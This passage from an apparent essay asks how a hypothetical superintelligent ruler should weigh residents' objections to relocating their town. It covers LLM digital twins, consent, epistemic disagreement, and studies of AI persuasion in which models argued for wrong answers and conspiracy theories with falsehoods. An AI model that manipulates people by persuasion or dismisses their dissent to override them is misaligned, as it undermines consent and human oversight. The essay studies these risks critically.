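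|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra answers helped the twins rank people's scores slightly more accurately, but brought their predictions hardly any closer to what each person said. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

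Some of the twins' errors would matter a great deal to a ruler that consulted them instead of people. Their answers varied less than the people's did on 94% of the outcomes, so unusual views tended to disappear. They were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. Their answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of their human counterparts, so a ruler that used the twins to learn what the valley thought of decisions by machines might underestimate the opposition.

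Someone's view on a specific question may be hard to work out from her other views. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined the part of people's answers that was stable over time and specific to both the person and the question. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, while a language model that had seen her other answers recovered 10%. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is small and by now old. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar finding from an analysis by Florès, in which twins with 500 of a person's own answers were no more accurate (0.757) than twins with only her demographics (0.765). On this evidence, a ruler that wants to know what a resident thinks about leaving the valley should ask her directly.

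Groups are easier to predict. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups about 84% of the time on European opinion surveys, without interviews or individual records to learn from. On questions its developers had held back from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution.

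Accuracy of this kind is weak evidence that a ruler understands a particular person. Suppose the valley's ruler predicts that all 10,000 residents will be better off after the move, and 100 end up worse off. Its predictions were right for 99% of residents, but it failed to identify anyone the move harmed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in personality tests, where models often had low average errors because they stayed close to the answers people in general would give. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) likewise warns that a model can match a population's summary figures without matching the individuals in it.

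These results don't show the limit of what a superintelligence could do. Park and colleagues may have got a better result partly because they used a newer model and partly because their interviews were close to their test questions. They estimate that the interviews directly answered about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A ruler could observe people for years instead of talking to them for two hours.

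A ruler could predict people's answers more accurately than their own earlier answers do. Suppose a resident gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Her answers on two different days would agree only 82% of the time, but a ruler that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

### If prediction were perfect

If the ruler could predict every objection in the valley word for word, along with the feelings behind it, it would learn no new facts from hearing them. Nobody in the valley would have private evidence any more, and it would hardly matter how accurately people described themselves. But they might still have authority over their own values.

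Mill thought that a person's own way of living is best because it is her own, even if it is not the best in itself. He complained that most reformers saw such spontaneity as an obstacle to what they judged best for mankind. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that a person's own say is special because she normally answers the question of what she intends to do by making up her mind, whereas an observer has to look for evidence. The ruler could predict her decision, but its prediction would not commit her to anything.

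Doctors already face a version of this problem when patients cannot speak for themselves and relatives, as they often must, guess what treatment they would want. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that these guesses were right 68% of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical tool that might do better. Using it for an unconscious patient is reasonable, but even if it were never wrong, few people would let a surgeon rely on it for a patient who was awake and able to answer.

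If the surgeon knows that the patient would refuse, that seems to be reason enough not to operate, but knowing that she would agree doesn't give him her permission. In the same way, the ruler could cancel the move because it predicted that people would refuse, but it could not treat predicted agreement as consent.

A perfect predictor might also find that a resident has no single answer. She might agree to the move if the ruler first told her about the hillside, and refuse if she had just been talking to the neighbour she would lose. The ruler would know both of these things but could not tell from them which answer was really hers. She could settle the matter by considering the hillside and the neighbour together and deciding.

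Many people care about deciding where they live as well as about where they end up. Asking a person before moving her therefore matters even if the ruler is certain to do what she would have chosen anyway. It is sometimes enough that a person would have agreed. Nobody expects a firefighter to wake a man and get his permission before carrying him out of a burning house, but a planned move leaves plenty of time to ask.

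This authority would cover much less than people might want. A woman can settle how much she minds living with the risk of a landslide, but not how fast the hillside is moving or whether her children should share the risk. Her say may deserve less weight if she came to want her life in the valley only because she never had a better option. Since the town has to make some decisions together, each person's authority over her own values cannot settle what all 10,000 residents should do.

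A ruler might also deny that people have this authority at all. Mill did not extend his principle to children or to peoples he called barbarians. He thought despotism over such peoples was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement, and he spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India. A superintelligent ruler could consider the residents at least as far below it as Mill considered those peoples below him, and use his exception to justify moving the town without asking them.

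## Should a superior reasoner change its mind when inferior reasoners disagree?

A superintelligent ruler would usually know more than the people who object to its plans. Philosophers call one person another's epistemic superior on a subject if she has better evidence or reasons better about it, and they call the other person her epistemic inferior. They have written mostly about disagreement between equals, or peers. *Inferior Disagreement* (Priest, 2015) argues that a superior is often wrong to dismiss an inferior's disagreement on the grounds that his inferiority explains it.

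### When superiority explains a disagreement

Priest counts an inferior as competent in a subject if he is more likely to form true beliefs about it than false ones, so being right 51 times in 100 is enough. If a superior had no opinion on a question, hearing a competent inferior's opinion would give her at least a slight reason to believe him. Priest argues that it would be arbitrary for this reason to vanish just because she had already formed an opinion.

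A superior can ignore incompetent inferiors who do no better than a coin toss. Others are wrong more often than chance, usually because of bias. Priest calls them "malicious", though they need not mean any harm. If a member of the Ku Klux Klan opposes a policy, that may be a sign that the policy is good, and his support would be a reason to reconsider it.

A competent inferior may also have evidence that he can't pass on. In one of Priest's examples, Tim and Tony interview the same job applicant. Tony, who grew up around the mafia and can detect dishonesty, distrusts the applicant, but when Tim asks why, he can only say "I can just tell." Priest calls such evidence non-shareable and ranks people by their shareable evidence alone, so an inferior can have evidence that the superior lacks. A resident who has walked the valley's hillside for forty years might be in Tony's position.

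Priest's rule is that a superior may dismiss a competent inferior's disagreement only if her superiority explains it. If a professor has read a damaging letter about an applicant and her colleague has not, the letter probably explains why they disagree about admitting him. But suppose two hockey scouts disagree about which player to recruit from a team. One has watched eight of the team's games and the other only seven of the same games, and nothing unusual happened in the game the second one missed. The first scout's extra evidence doesn't explain the disagreement, so he should become less confident and look again.

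In Priest's SMART STUDENT case, a professor hands out a model essay that he has checked several times. A student tells him that a comma on page two should be a semicolon. The professor is much better at grammar, but he knows that writers overlook their own mistakes and that the student can spot one. He can't say where she has gone wrong, so he can't dismiss her objection. Priest thinks the professor should lose less confidence than if a colleague had objected, but should check the comma just as carefully.

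The inferior's opinion can even count for more than a peer's. In NO EXCUSES, a philosopher has a theory about when moral excuses are justified, and has already heard what her colleagues think of it. Her sister, who isn't a philosopher, disagrees. Priest argues that the philosopher should lower her confidence more than she would if another colleague disagreed. Her colleagues have had much the same education and are likely to miss the same things she does, whereas her sister might notice something they have all overlooked.

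One could reply that the student is the professor's equal at finding errors in the professor's own essay, so neither case involves an inferior. Priest answers that if we ranked people question by question, we could no longer say that history professors know more history than their students. For the valley, it matters little whether we call the residents inferior, because the ruler can be far better at geology overall and still be wrong about a particular spring.

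How strictly the ruler applies Priest's rule matters more. A superintelligence could always think of some way its superiority might explain an objection. It could suppose that the resident hasn't seen the survey or didn't understand it. If either explanation is correct, she should drop her objection once she has the survey and understands it. If she still objects, the ruler needs a better explanation.

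### What the ruler may assume about itself

The debate about disagreement between peers helps show how much a superior can rely on her own judgement when deciding whether to trust someone who disagrees with her. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines two equally good judges of horse races who disagree about which horse won. He argues that each should think the other just as likely to be right. Otherwise, if one judge were entitled to be 70% sure of his own answer each time they disagreed, after enough disagreements he could be almost certain that he was the better judge without anyone having checked who won.

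Elga extends this to disagreements between superior and inferior reasoners. When someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right in a disagreement under those circumstances. A ruler that would have expected to be right in 95 of 100 such disputes can therefore be 95% confident that it is right.

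Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, objects to giving a peer's opinion the same weight as your own, and argues that what you should believe depends on your total evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of rain, and one forecaster says 20% while her equally good colleague says 80%. Splitting the difference would put both at 50%, but Kelly finds it implausible that the forecaster who read the evidence correctly must revise her opinion as much as the one who misread it.

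On Kelly's view, a ruler that has read the geology correctly can hold its position more firmly. But it may feel just as sure when it has misread the geology. In a passage Priest quotes, Kelly accepts that even someone who has judged the evidence correctly should give a peer's opinion some weight, because nobody has a God's-eye view of which of them is right.

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends a principle he calls Independence. When you decide how much to trust someone who disagrees with you about a question, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own answer. So the ruler could not dismiss opponents of the move as mistaken just because its own reasoning led it to think the move is good.

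The ruler could still rely on facts about how reliable its methods are. Christensen describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Each should become much less confident. In a second case, one friend has worked it out several times on paper and on a calculator, and always got $43. The other claims to have been just as careful but still says $45. Christensen thinks the first friend can stay confident, because two careful and sincere people would almost never get different answers. She knows that she isn't joking or confused, but she can't be as sure about her friend. She could have made this argument before she saw the bill, so it doesn't depend on her sum being right.

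A superintelligent ruler might often be in her position when the dispute is about geology, because it could point to thousands of landslides it had predicted correctly. Independence would then give the residents little protection. But Christensen notes that on most controversial issues, nobody is entitled to the confidence we have in simple sums. Whether the town should move is more like those issues than like a sum.

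It also matters who kept the ruler's record. Anyone can see whether a hillside has collapsed, but it is much harder to see whether people are better off after a move. If the ruler judged its past moves by its own standards and counted every past objection as the objector's mistake, it would grow more confident in its judgement even though nobody had checked it. Elga finds the same reasoning absurd in the horse-race judge.

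### Weighing one objection

Bayes' rule shows how much an objection should change the ruler's mind. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. A ruler that is 99% sure the move is good for the town thinks the odds are 99:1 that it is good. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an objection is if the ruler is wrong than if it is right:

likelihood ratio = P(objection, if the move is bad) ÷ P(objection, if the move is good)

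odds that the move is good, after the objection = odds before ÷ likelihood ratio

Suppose a ruler is 99% sure that a move is good, and a resident who is right 60% of the time objects. She objects to 60% of bad moves and 40% of good ones, so her objection is 1.5 times as likely if the move is bad. It lowers the odds that the move is good from 99:1 to 66:1, which leaves the ruler 98.5% sure.

Suppose instead that 20% of residents would object to a bad move and 2% to a good one. The ruler picks one resident at random, and she objects. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds that the move is good fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, and the chance of a mistake rises from 1% to about 9%.

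This second resident is no better a judge than the first. She would let four out of five bad moves pass without objecting, and if good and bad moves were equally common, she would be right 59% of the time. But her objection shifts the ruler's view much more than the first resident's does, because people like her so rarely object to good moves. Her general ability matters less than how much more often she objects to bad moves than to good ones.

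Priest's test of competence can therefore mislead the ruler. If 99% of its plans are good, a resident who approves of everything will be right 99% of the time, but the ruler learns nothing from her approval. A complainer who objects to 90% of bad plans and 60% of good ones will be wrong about most plans, so he is incompetent by Priest's definition. Yet his objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as that of the resident who is right 60% of the time.

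These figures apply only if the resident is chosen at random. In a town of 10,000, about 200 people would object even to a good move, and some of them would be right that it was bad for them. So the ruler learns almost nothing from the fact that somebody objects, and much more from how many people do.

Silence is evidence too. At the same rates, 98% of residents would stay silent about a good move and 80% about a bad one, so a randomly chosen resident who says nothing raises the odds from 99:1 to about 121:1. If the ruler asks ten residents at random, and each makes up her own mind, their answers change the odds as follows:

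| Objectors among ten residents | Odds that the move is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 753:1 |
| 1 | about 61:1 |
| 2 | about 5:1 |
| 3 | about 1:2.4 |

With three objectors, the ruler should think the move is probably a mistake. But if two of them are only repeating what the third told them, the ruler has heard just one independent objection, and the odds are about 41 to 1 in favour of the move. A neighbour who checks an objection for herself before repeating it does add some evidence.

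The ruler can also go wrong by looking only at the share of the whole town that objects. Suppose only the valley's 100 shepherds know that the spring at the new site runs dry in August, and 90 of them object. That raises the town's share by less than one percentage point, which the ruler could easily miss. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) describes a similar problem in how developers label training data. When people disagree about whether a post is hate speech, developers often keep the majority's answer and discard the rest, even though the minority may include the people who know most about the subject.

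A ruler that dismisses dissent is making a claim about these rates. If it says that people always complain about being moved, it is claiming that about as many would object to a good move as to a bad one. That could be true, and Bentham's Bulldog, who expects loud protest when an AI gets something important right, gives a reason to think it sometimes would be. But the ruler needs evidence, such as how people reacted to earlier moves that turned out well or badly. It can't cite its own intelligence, because its 99:1 odds should already account for that, as well as for the possibility that it has reasoned badly.

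Even a large change in the odds may not be worth acting on. Priest gives the example of someone who hears that she may have miscalculated a tip by a dollar. She should be less sure of her sum, but she can reasonably keep reading the Treaty of Versailles instead of recalculating the tip. When checking is as easy as glancing out of the window, it can be worth doing even if the objector is probably wrong. A ruler that can recheck its calculations in seconds therefore has less of an excuse for not checking than a busy person does.

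### Objections the ruler saw coming

One piece of evidence screens off another if it already contains everything the other would add. A barometer can help a sailor predict a storm, but a sailor who already knows the exact air pressure learns nothing more from it. Similarly, a ruler that knew the elderly man depended on his neighbour, and gave that its proper weight, would learn nothing when he objected for that reason. It would have considered his objection equally likely whether or not the move was good for the town, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

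But a ruler can foresee an objection without having weighed it, and in that case foreseeing it is no reason to dismiss it. The ruler might know from past moves that people over 80 usually object, but not know why. If it has never asked whether they are right, its 99:1 odds don't yet reflect their reasons. The prediction itself may be evidence that the move is bad for them, and the ruler should take that into account as soon as it makes the prediction.

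The ruler can't always tell whether its predictions left something out. Christensen points out that if you work out a sum and get 43, reflecting that you got 43 doesn't make you more confident in the answer. Learning that a reliable friend also got 43 would, because you might have made a mistake that she didn't. A ruler that imagines how a resident would respond risks checking its predictions against themselves. If its picture of the valley leaves out the spring, the imagined resident may not mention the spring either.

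An objection that the ruler didn't expect is evidence of a gap in its model. Suppose a young engineer objects to the move, even though it would give her a bigger house and a shorter journey to work, and the ruler had put the chance of her objecting at only 1%. The ruler has probably missed something about her or about the new site. She may have quarrelled with her future neighbours or noticed that the access road floods.

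The number of objections can also reveal a gap in the ruler's knowledge. If each of 10,000 residents decided independently and had a 2% chance of objecting to the move, there would almost always be between 160 and 240 objections. If 900 people objected, the ruler would have to be wrong about the move, the residents or how much they influence one another. It could discover this only by letting people object and counting them, however accurate its earlier predictions were.

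### When people keep disagreeing

Some residents will still object after the ruler has heard them out and explained itself. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. His agreement theorem assumes that they started with the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, and that both update perfectly by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that their current probabilities are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Their current probabilities must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never shared it.

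They can reach agreement this way because an opinion carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose the ruler announces that it is 99% sure the move is good. A resident who knows how good its forecasts are would normally agree, but she says 60%. The ruler can infer that she has seen fairly strong evidence against the move, so it lowers its estimate to 90%. She sees that it is still at 90% after taking her opinion into account, so she raises her own estimate. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if the possibilities are finite, two people who take turns like this will agree after a finite number of steps.

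None of Aumann's assumptions would hold exactly in the valley, so his theorem does not rule out lasting disagreement there. It does help narrow down the causes. Unshared evidence can start a disagreement between two people who meet his conditions but can't sustain it, so a lasting disagreement must have another cause, such as mistrust. Even a fully rational resident has no reason to move all the way to the ruler's figure if she suspects it is exaggerating. If the ruler then treats her as irrational, it may miss what she knows.

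The residents will often be irrational. People cling to opinions out of pride or habit, and a ruler that understands this will give less weight to their persistence. But it should still ask how much more often people persist when they are right. Take the randomly chosen resident whose objection lowered the odds to 9.9:1, and suppose the ruler shows her its survey. If half of those who object to a bad move would still object after seeing the survey, but only a tenth of those who object to a good move would, her persistence lowers the odds to about 2:1. If 80% of both groups would persist, the odds stay at 9.9:1. The ruler could also be at fault, for instance if its training gave it a mistaken starting point that later evidence never corrected.

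Persistent disagreement is stronger evidence when people have had a chance to learn something new. If a resident makes the same complaint every morning for a year without learning anything new, the repetitions add little to the first complaint. But if she spends a year at the new site and still thinks the move is a mistake, the ruler should treat her continued objection as further evidence, because what she saw there could have changed her mind.

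The disagreement could also be about values, which Aumann's theorem doesn't cover because it applies only to probabilities. The ruler and a resident could agree exactly on how likely the hillside is to collapse and still disagree about whether to leave. The ruler could test for this by asking people what they expect to happen. If their forecasts match its own and they still object, more data about the hillside is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

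Disagreement about values may be evidence that a ruler has made a mistake. In *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, Nguyen (2010) argues that moral reasoning can go wrong like any other kind, so when someone who usually judges well disagrees with you, that is some evidence of an error in your reasoning. Nguyen compares this to checking your maths homework against another student's, where you don't copy her answer but have reason to doubt both if they differ. In *An Ethics of Uncertainty* (2011), Nguyen adds that the disagreement still counts after you have rechecked your reasoning and found no mistake, especially if it is long-standing and intractable.

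Nguyen is mainly concerned with moral peers, and a superintelligent ruler might not think it had any in the valley. However, someone can know far more than others without being a better judge of right and wrong. The Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) taught that everyone has an innate ability to tell good from bad. According to *Wang Yangming on ‘Unquestioning Obedience’ and Epistemic Superiority*, he thought even the sages made mistakes, and he asked his students to point out his faults. If Wang is right about people, the residents' moral objections deserve some weight from a ruler that knows much more than they do.

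Wang also thought that selfish desires could cloud this ability, and he sometimes rejected an opponent's view for that reason. The ruler might likewise reject the view of a woman who opposes the move because she would lose her orchard. She would probably object whether or not the move was good for everyone else, so her objection is weak evidence of how it would affect them. But the loss of her orchard is also one of the move's harms, and the ruler has to count it when deciding whether the move is good for the town.

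## Does losing the argument show that an objector is wrong?

A ruler could judge how much weight an objection deserves by arguing with the objector and seeing who wins. People often do this. If a resident says that the new site floods but can't say where or when, her neighbours will reasonably give her objection less weight. But the test works only if a true position is easier to defend than a false one, and if the two sides are close enough in skill for that advantage to affect who wins.

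Suppose two people argue equally well, and whoever is right wins 70% of the time. Each is then about 2.3 times as likely to win when right as when wrong. Now suppose a superintelligent ruler wins 99% of arguments with residents when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. It is only 1.01 times as likely to win when right, so a resident's defeat is almost no evidence that she was mistaken. Similarly, Magnus Carlsen could take over a losing position against an amateur and usually still win, so the result wouldn't show which side was ahead when he took over.

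A defeat for the ruler would be more informative. With these invented numbers, the ruler loses twice as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so a loss should double the odds that it is wrong. But it would very rarely lose unless another AI of similar ability argued the resident's side.

An experiment with an older AI model gives some evidence that winning an argument is a weaker sign of being right when the winner is more skilled at persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz with two options per question. A chat partner tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either a person paid for succeeding or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

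People chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. Right answers were easier to argue for, but Claude's lead over humans was larger for wrong ones. People were 2.4 times as likely to agree with a human who argued for the right answer as with one who argued for the wrong answer, but only 1.9 times as likely with Claude. Both ratios overstate how much the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because people already knew some of the answers.

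### Keeping a belief without an answer

A resident who can't answer the ruler's argument still has to decide what to believe. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that someone can sometimes know a conclusion is false even after spending time on the argument for it, finding each step compelling and being unable to say where it goes wrong. He calls such arguments "apparently flawless". Many people can't find the flaw in Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they still know that things move. Fantl thinks people can also keep their knowledge on controversial questions in politics, ethics and science, where clever people have an interest in devising convincing arguments.

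Fantl uses Bayes' rule to show that someone can reasonably stay confident that an argument is misleading after finding no flaw in it, if she would probably have missed the flaw anyway. Suppose a resident is 95% sure that an argument is misleading, and that she would find no flaw in 98% of sound arguments. If the argument came from a neighbour, and she would miss the flaw in only 20% of the neighbour's misleading arguments, finding none should lower her confidence to about 79%. If it came from the ruler, and she would miss the flaw in 90% of the ruler's misleading arguments, finding none should lower her confidence only to about 94.6%, because she should have expected to lose whether or not she was right.

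Someone who can't judge landslide models should give little weight to how convincing one seems to her, even though the argument itself could contain good evidence. Fantl defends this kind of caution with a case he borrows from Christensen. A man solves a logic puzzle and then learns that he has taken a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong. He should trust his answer much less, even if he is one of the people the drug doesn't affect.

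The same modesty need not make her doubt her own reasons, because she may be much better at judging those. The elderly man in the valley knows how his mornings go. If the ruler argues from the records of thousands of relocated pensioners that he will manage just as well without his neighbour, he may find no fault in the statistics and still know that he won't. He doesn't know nearly as well how fast the hillside is moving. He may have good reason to believe the ruler about that because of its record of predicting landslides, and he would have that reason without hearing any argument.

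Fantl's defence protects only what people already know. A resident who is merely certain that the hillside is safe can lose the argument and feel just as the elderly man does. Finding a flaw in the argument isn't much more reliable, since Fantl warns that people biased towards their own views also find flaws in sound arguments. In *Let Me Think About It More*, Nathan Ballantyne questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge. Fantl's book also discusses an earlier case of Ballantyne's, in which someone who once thought hard about an economic question finds, fifteen years later, hundreds of relevant articles and books he hasn't read. His old belief may no longer be rational, even though he knows of no particular mistake in it. Residents who know how much the ruler has read are in much the same position.

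### Epistemic learned helplessness

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further than Fantl in a 2013 essay, later reposted as *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, several of whom were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history.

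He no longer lets such arguments change his mind, and accepts what professors of archaeology believe. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true. He follows this policy mainly in fields he knows little about, but thinks it suits most people most of the time, because otherwise anyone who argues well could convince them of anything.

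Residents could test whether they need the policy by asking the ruler to make the best case for staying in the valley. If it convinces them to stay as easily as it convinced them to leave, they should stop treating their conviction as evidence. The ruler could defeat this test by making one of the cases badly on purpose.

The policy protects errors as well as knowledge. Alexander says people who don't follow it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he admits that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. When the slaveholder W. H. Brisbane couldn't refute an antislavery argument, the policy would have let him keep his slaves by telling himself that clever people can prove anything. If the hillside really is about to collapse, residents who have stopped listening to arguments may die there unless they trust the ruler for other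 reasons.

### How well AI systems persuade people

Current AI systems are already better than very good human debaters at changing people's minds in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

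| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers.

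The AI won largely by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders were more convincing when they made more factual claims, accurate or not, and listeners could hardly tell when they were making things up.

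An earlier and larger study found that some ways of making AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The models were most persuasive when told to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

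Unlike those two studies, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether truth is easier to argue for, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief by an average of 12 to 14 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12 to 13 when it argued against one, so truth had no clear average advantage. Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

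Telling the AI to use only accurate claims restored much of the advantage of arguing for the truth. The case for a conspiracy theory then raised belief by less than 5 points, while the case against still lowered it by 11. So losing an argument to an honest ruler would be better evidence that the objector is wrong than losing to a dishonest one. But the instruction worked because the model could usually classify its own claims correctly as true or false. An honest ruler that wrongly believed the new spring was reliable would still say it was. Honesty would therefore help residents least when the ruler is unknowingly wrong, which is when their objections matter most.

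None of this shows that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. The people in these studies were paid volunteers chatting by text, mostly about subjects that had little to do with their own lives, and someone defending her home of forty years may be much harder to persuade. The AI's average effect in the 2026 study also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points, and they note that there may be hard psychological limits to persuasion.

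Unlike these models, a ruler could also talk to a resident every day for years and learn which arguments work on her. Telling the models about the person they were talking to added less than one point to their persuasive effect in 2025, but a superintelligence might make far better use of what it knew. We can't tell from the studies how persuasive it would be, but they make it hard to believe that an ordinary resident would beat it in an argument.

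### What the ruler learns from winning

The randomly chosen resident's objection lowered the odds that the move is good from 99:1 to 9.9:1. She withdraws it after the ruler replies. If the ruler would persuade 95% of such objectors whether or not the move is good, her withdrawal is no evidence either way, and the odds should stay at 9.9:1. A ruler that stops counting her as an objector and returns to 99:1 discards the evidence her objection provided.

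Withdrawing an objection sometimes shows that the objector was wrong. If she opposed a move only because she thought the new site had no school, and the ruler shows her the school, her reason for objecting is gone. But if she withdraws only because she has run out of replies, that doesn't show she was wrong.

A resident who still objects after hearing the ruler's best case may have evidence she can't put into words, or she may just be stubborn. The ruler can learn more from her than from a resident who gives in, but only if people hold out more often when the move is bad. The same condition applies to people who still object after seeing the survey.

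The ruler may be unable to tell from the argument alone which kind of person it is dealing with. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay cites Buck v. Bell, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons. Most people now think he was right, but the student concedes that he may just have been lucky. Someone who has walked the hillside for forty years might likewise be unable to say what is wrong with the plan. The ruler would probably learn more by asking her to point to the places that worry her than by arguing with her again.

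### Recording objections before answering them

A ruler that wanted to learn from objections should record them before answering them. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how far each person's opinion moved only because they asked for it both before and after the conversation. If the ruler explains its plan at a meeting and then takes a vote, it can't tell how much of the agreement its explanation produced.

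The ruler shouldn't rely on first reactions alone. Many residents will object because they haven't heard about the landslide risk, and will gladly change their minds when they do. The ruler could ask people what they think and why, show them the survey without arguing for the move, and ask again. It would make its case only after that, and then ask a third time. Comparing the answers would help it separate what people had learned from what it had talked them into, though the survey could be slanted. The ruler could also keep its replies short and slow, which would give people more time to think of objections.

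The ruler should also ask residents again some months later. If they agree to the move in March but most have gone back to their old opinion by December, the ruler can't use their earlier agreement to justify going ahead. Their change of mind wouldn't show that the old opinion was right, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

Recording objections before the argument starts doesn't undo earlier influence. If a ruler had spent years shaping what people want, it might already have influenced every opinion it recorded. Recording objections first would still preserve specific claims that might otherwise be lost in the argument. If a resident says that the spring runs dry in August and then loses the argument, the ruler can still check the spring in August.

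## How could the ruler find the correct objections among the mistaken ones?

The claim that the spring runs dry in August is easy to check, because anyone can go and look. Many other objections are harder to check. If 900 residents object to the move, they may give hundreds of different reasons, most of them mistaken, and the ruler has to decide which are worth investigating. It will normally decide based on what it already believes about the valley and its people. If a false belief led it to a bad plan, the same belief can make a correct objection look wrong.

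Suppose the ruler has good rainfall records but doesn't know about a crack in the rock that drains the spring every summer. It checks the resident's objection by rerunning its model, which again predicts water in August. The ruler then looks for a reason why she would say otherwise. Perhaps she visited in a drought year or doesn't want to lose her orchard. Even if both are true, the spring could still run dry.

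A very capable reasoner can always find an explanation like this, so Priest's rule that superiority must explain the disagreement gives little protection when the superior writes the explanation. The ruler could test its explanations by writing them for objections to past moves without looking at how those moves turned out. If it can explain away the correct objections as convincingly as the mistaken ones, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the objector is wrong.

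Philosophers call the circular version of this reasoning bootstrapping. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes a reasoner who hears that her reasoning is unreliable and uses that same reasoning to conclude that the warning must be misleading. She could dismiss every warning this way. The paper also cites studies in which language models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback and changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. Other studies found that models used as judges favoured their own work, even when it contained mistakes. Those models are old now, and a superintelligence might review its own reasoning far better. But if it reviews the same incomplete records, it will still miss the crack in the rock.

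### Why a good overall record is not enough

A ruler could reply that it nearly always judges objections correctly. Agolli's paper about an AI agent that assesses its own reasoning shows why this might not be enough. The paper focuses on akrasia, which here means believing something while judging that the belief is unjustified.

In Agolli's invented example, the agent has received a warning about each of its 1,000 conclusions. Nine in ten warnings are accurate, so 900 conclusions rest on faulty reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. One process in the agent selects which conclusions to keep, using an internal signal that is usually present when the reasoning was sound. A separate process, the self-assessment, can't use that signal. It assesses whether each conclusion is justified by using a different cue, such as the result of a fallible check.

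| What the agent does | What its self-assessment does | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Drops the conclusion | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops the conclusion | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment correctly approves 38 + 2 = 40 conclusions and correctly rejects 44 + 836 = 880, so it is right 920 times out of 1,000. If the designers let the self-assessment overrule the agent, it would change the outcome only in the second row, where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those 101 cases.

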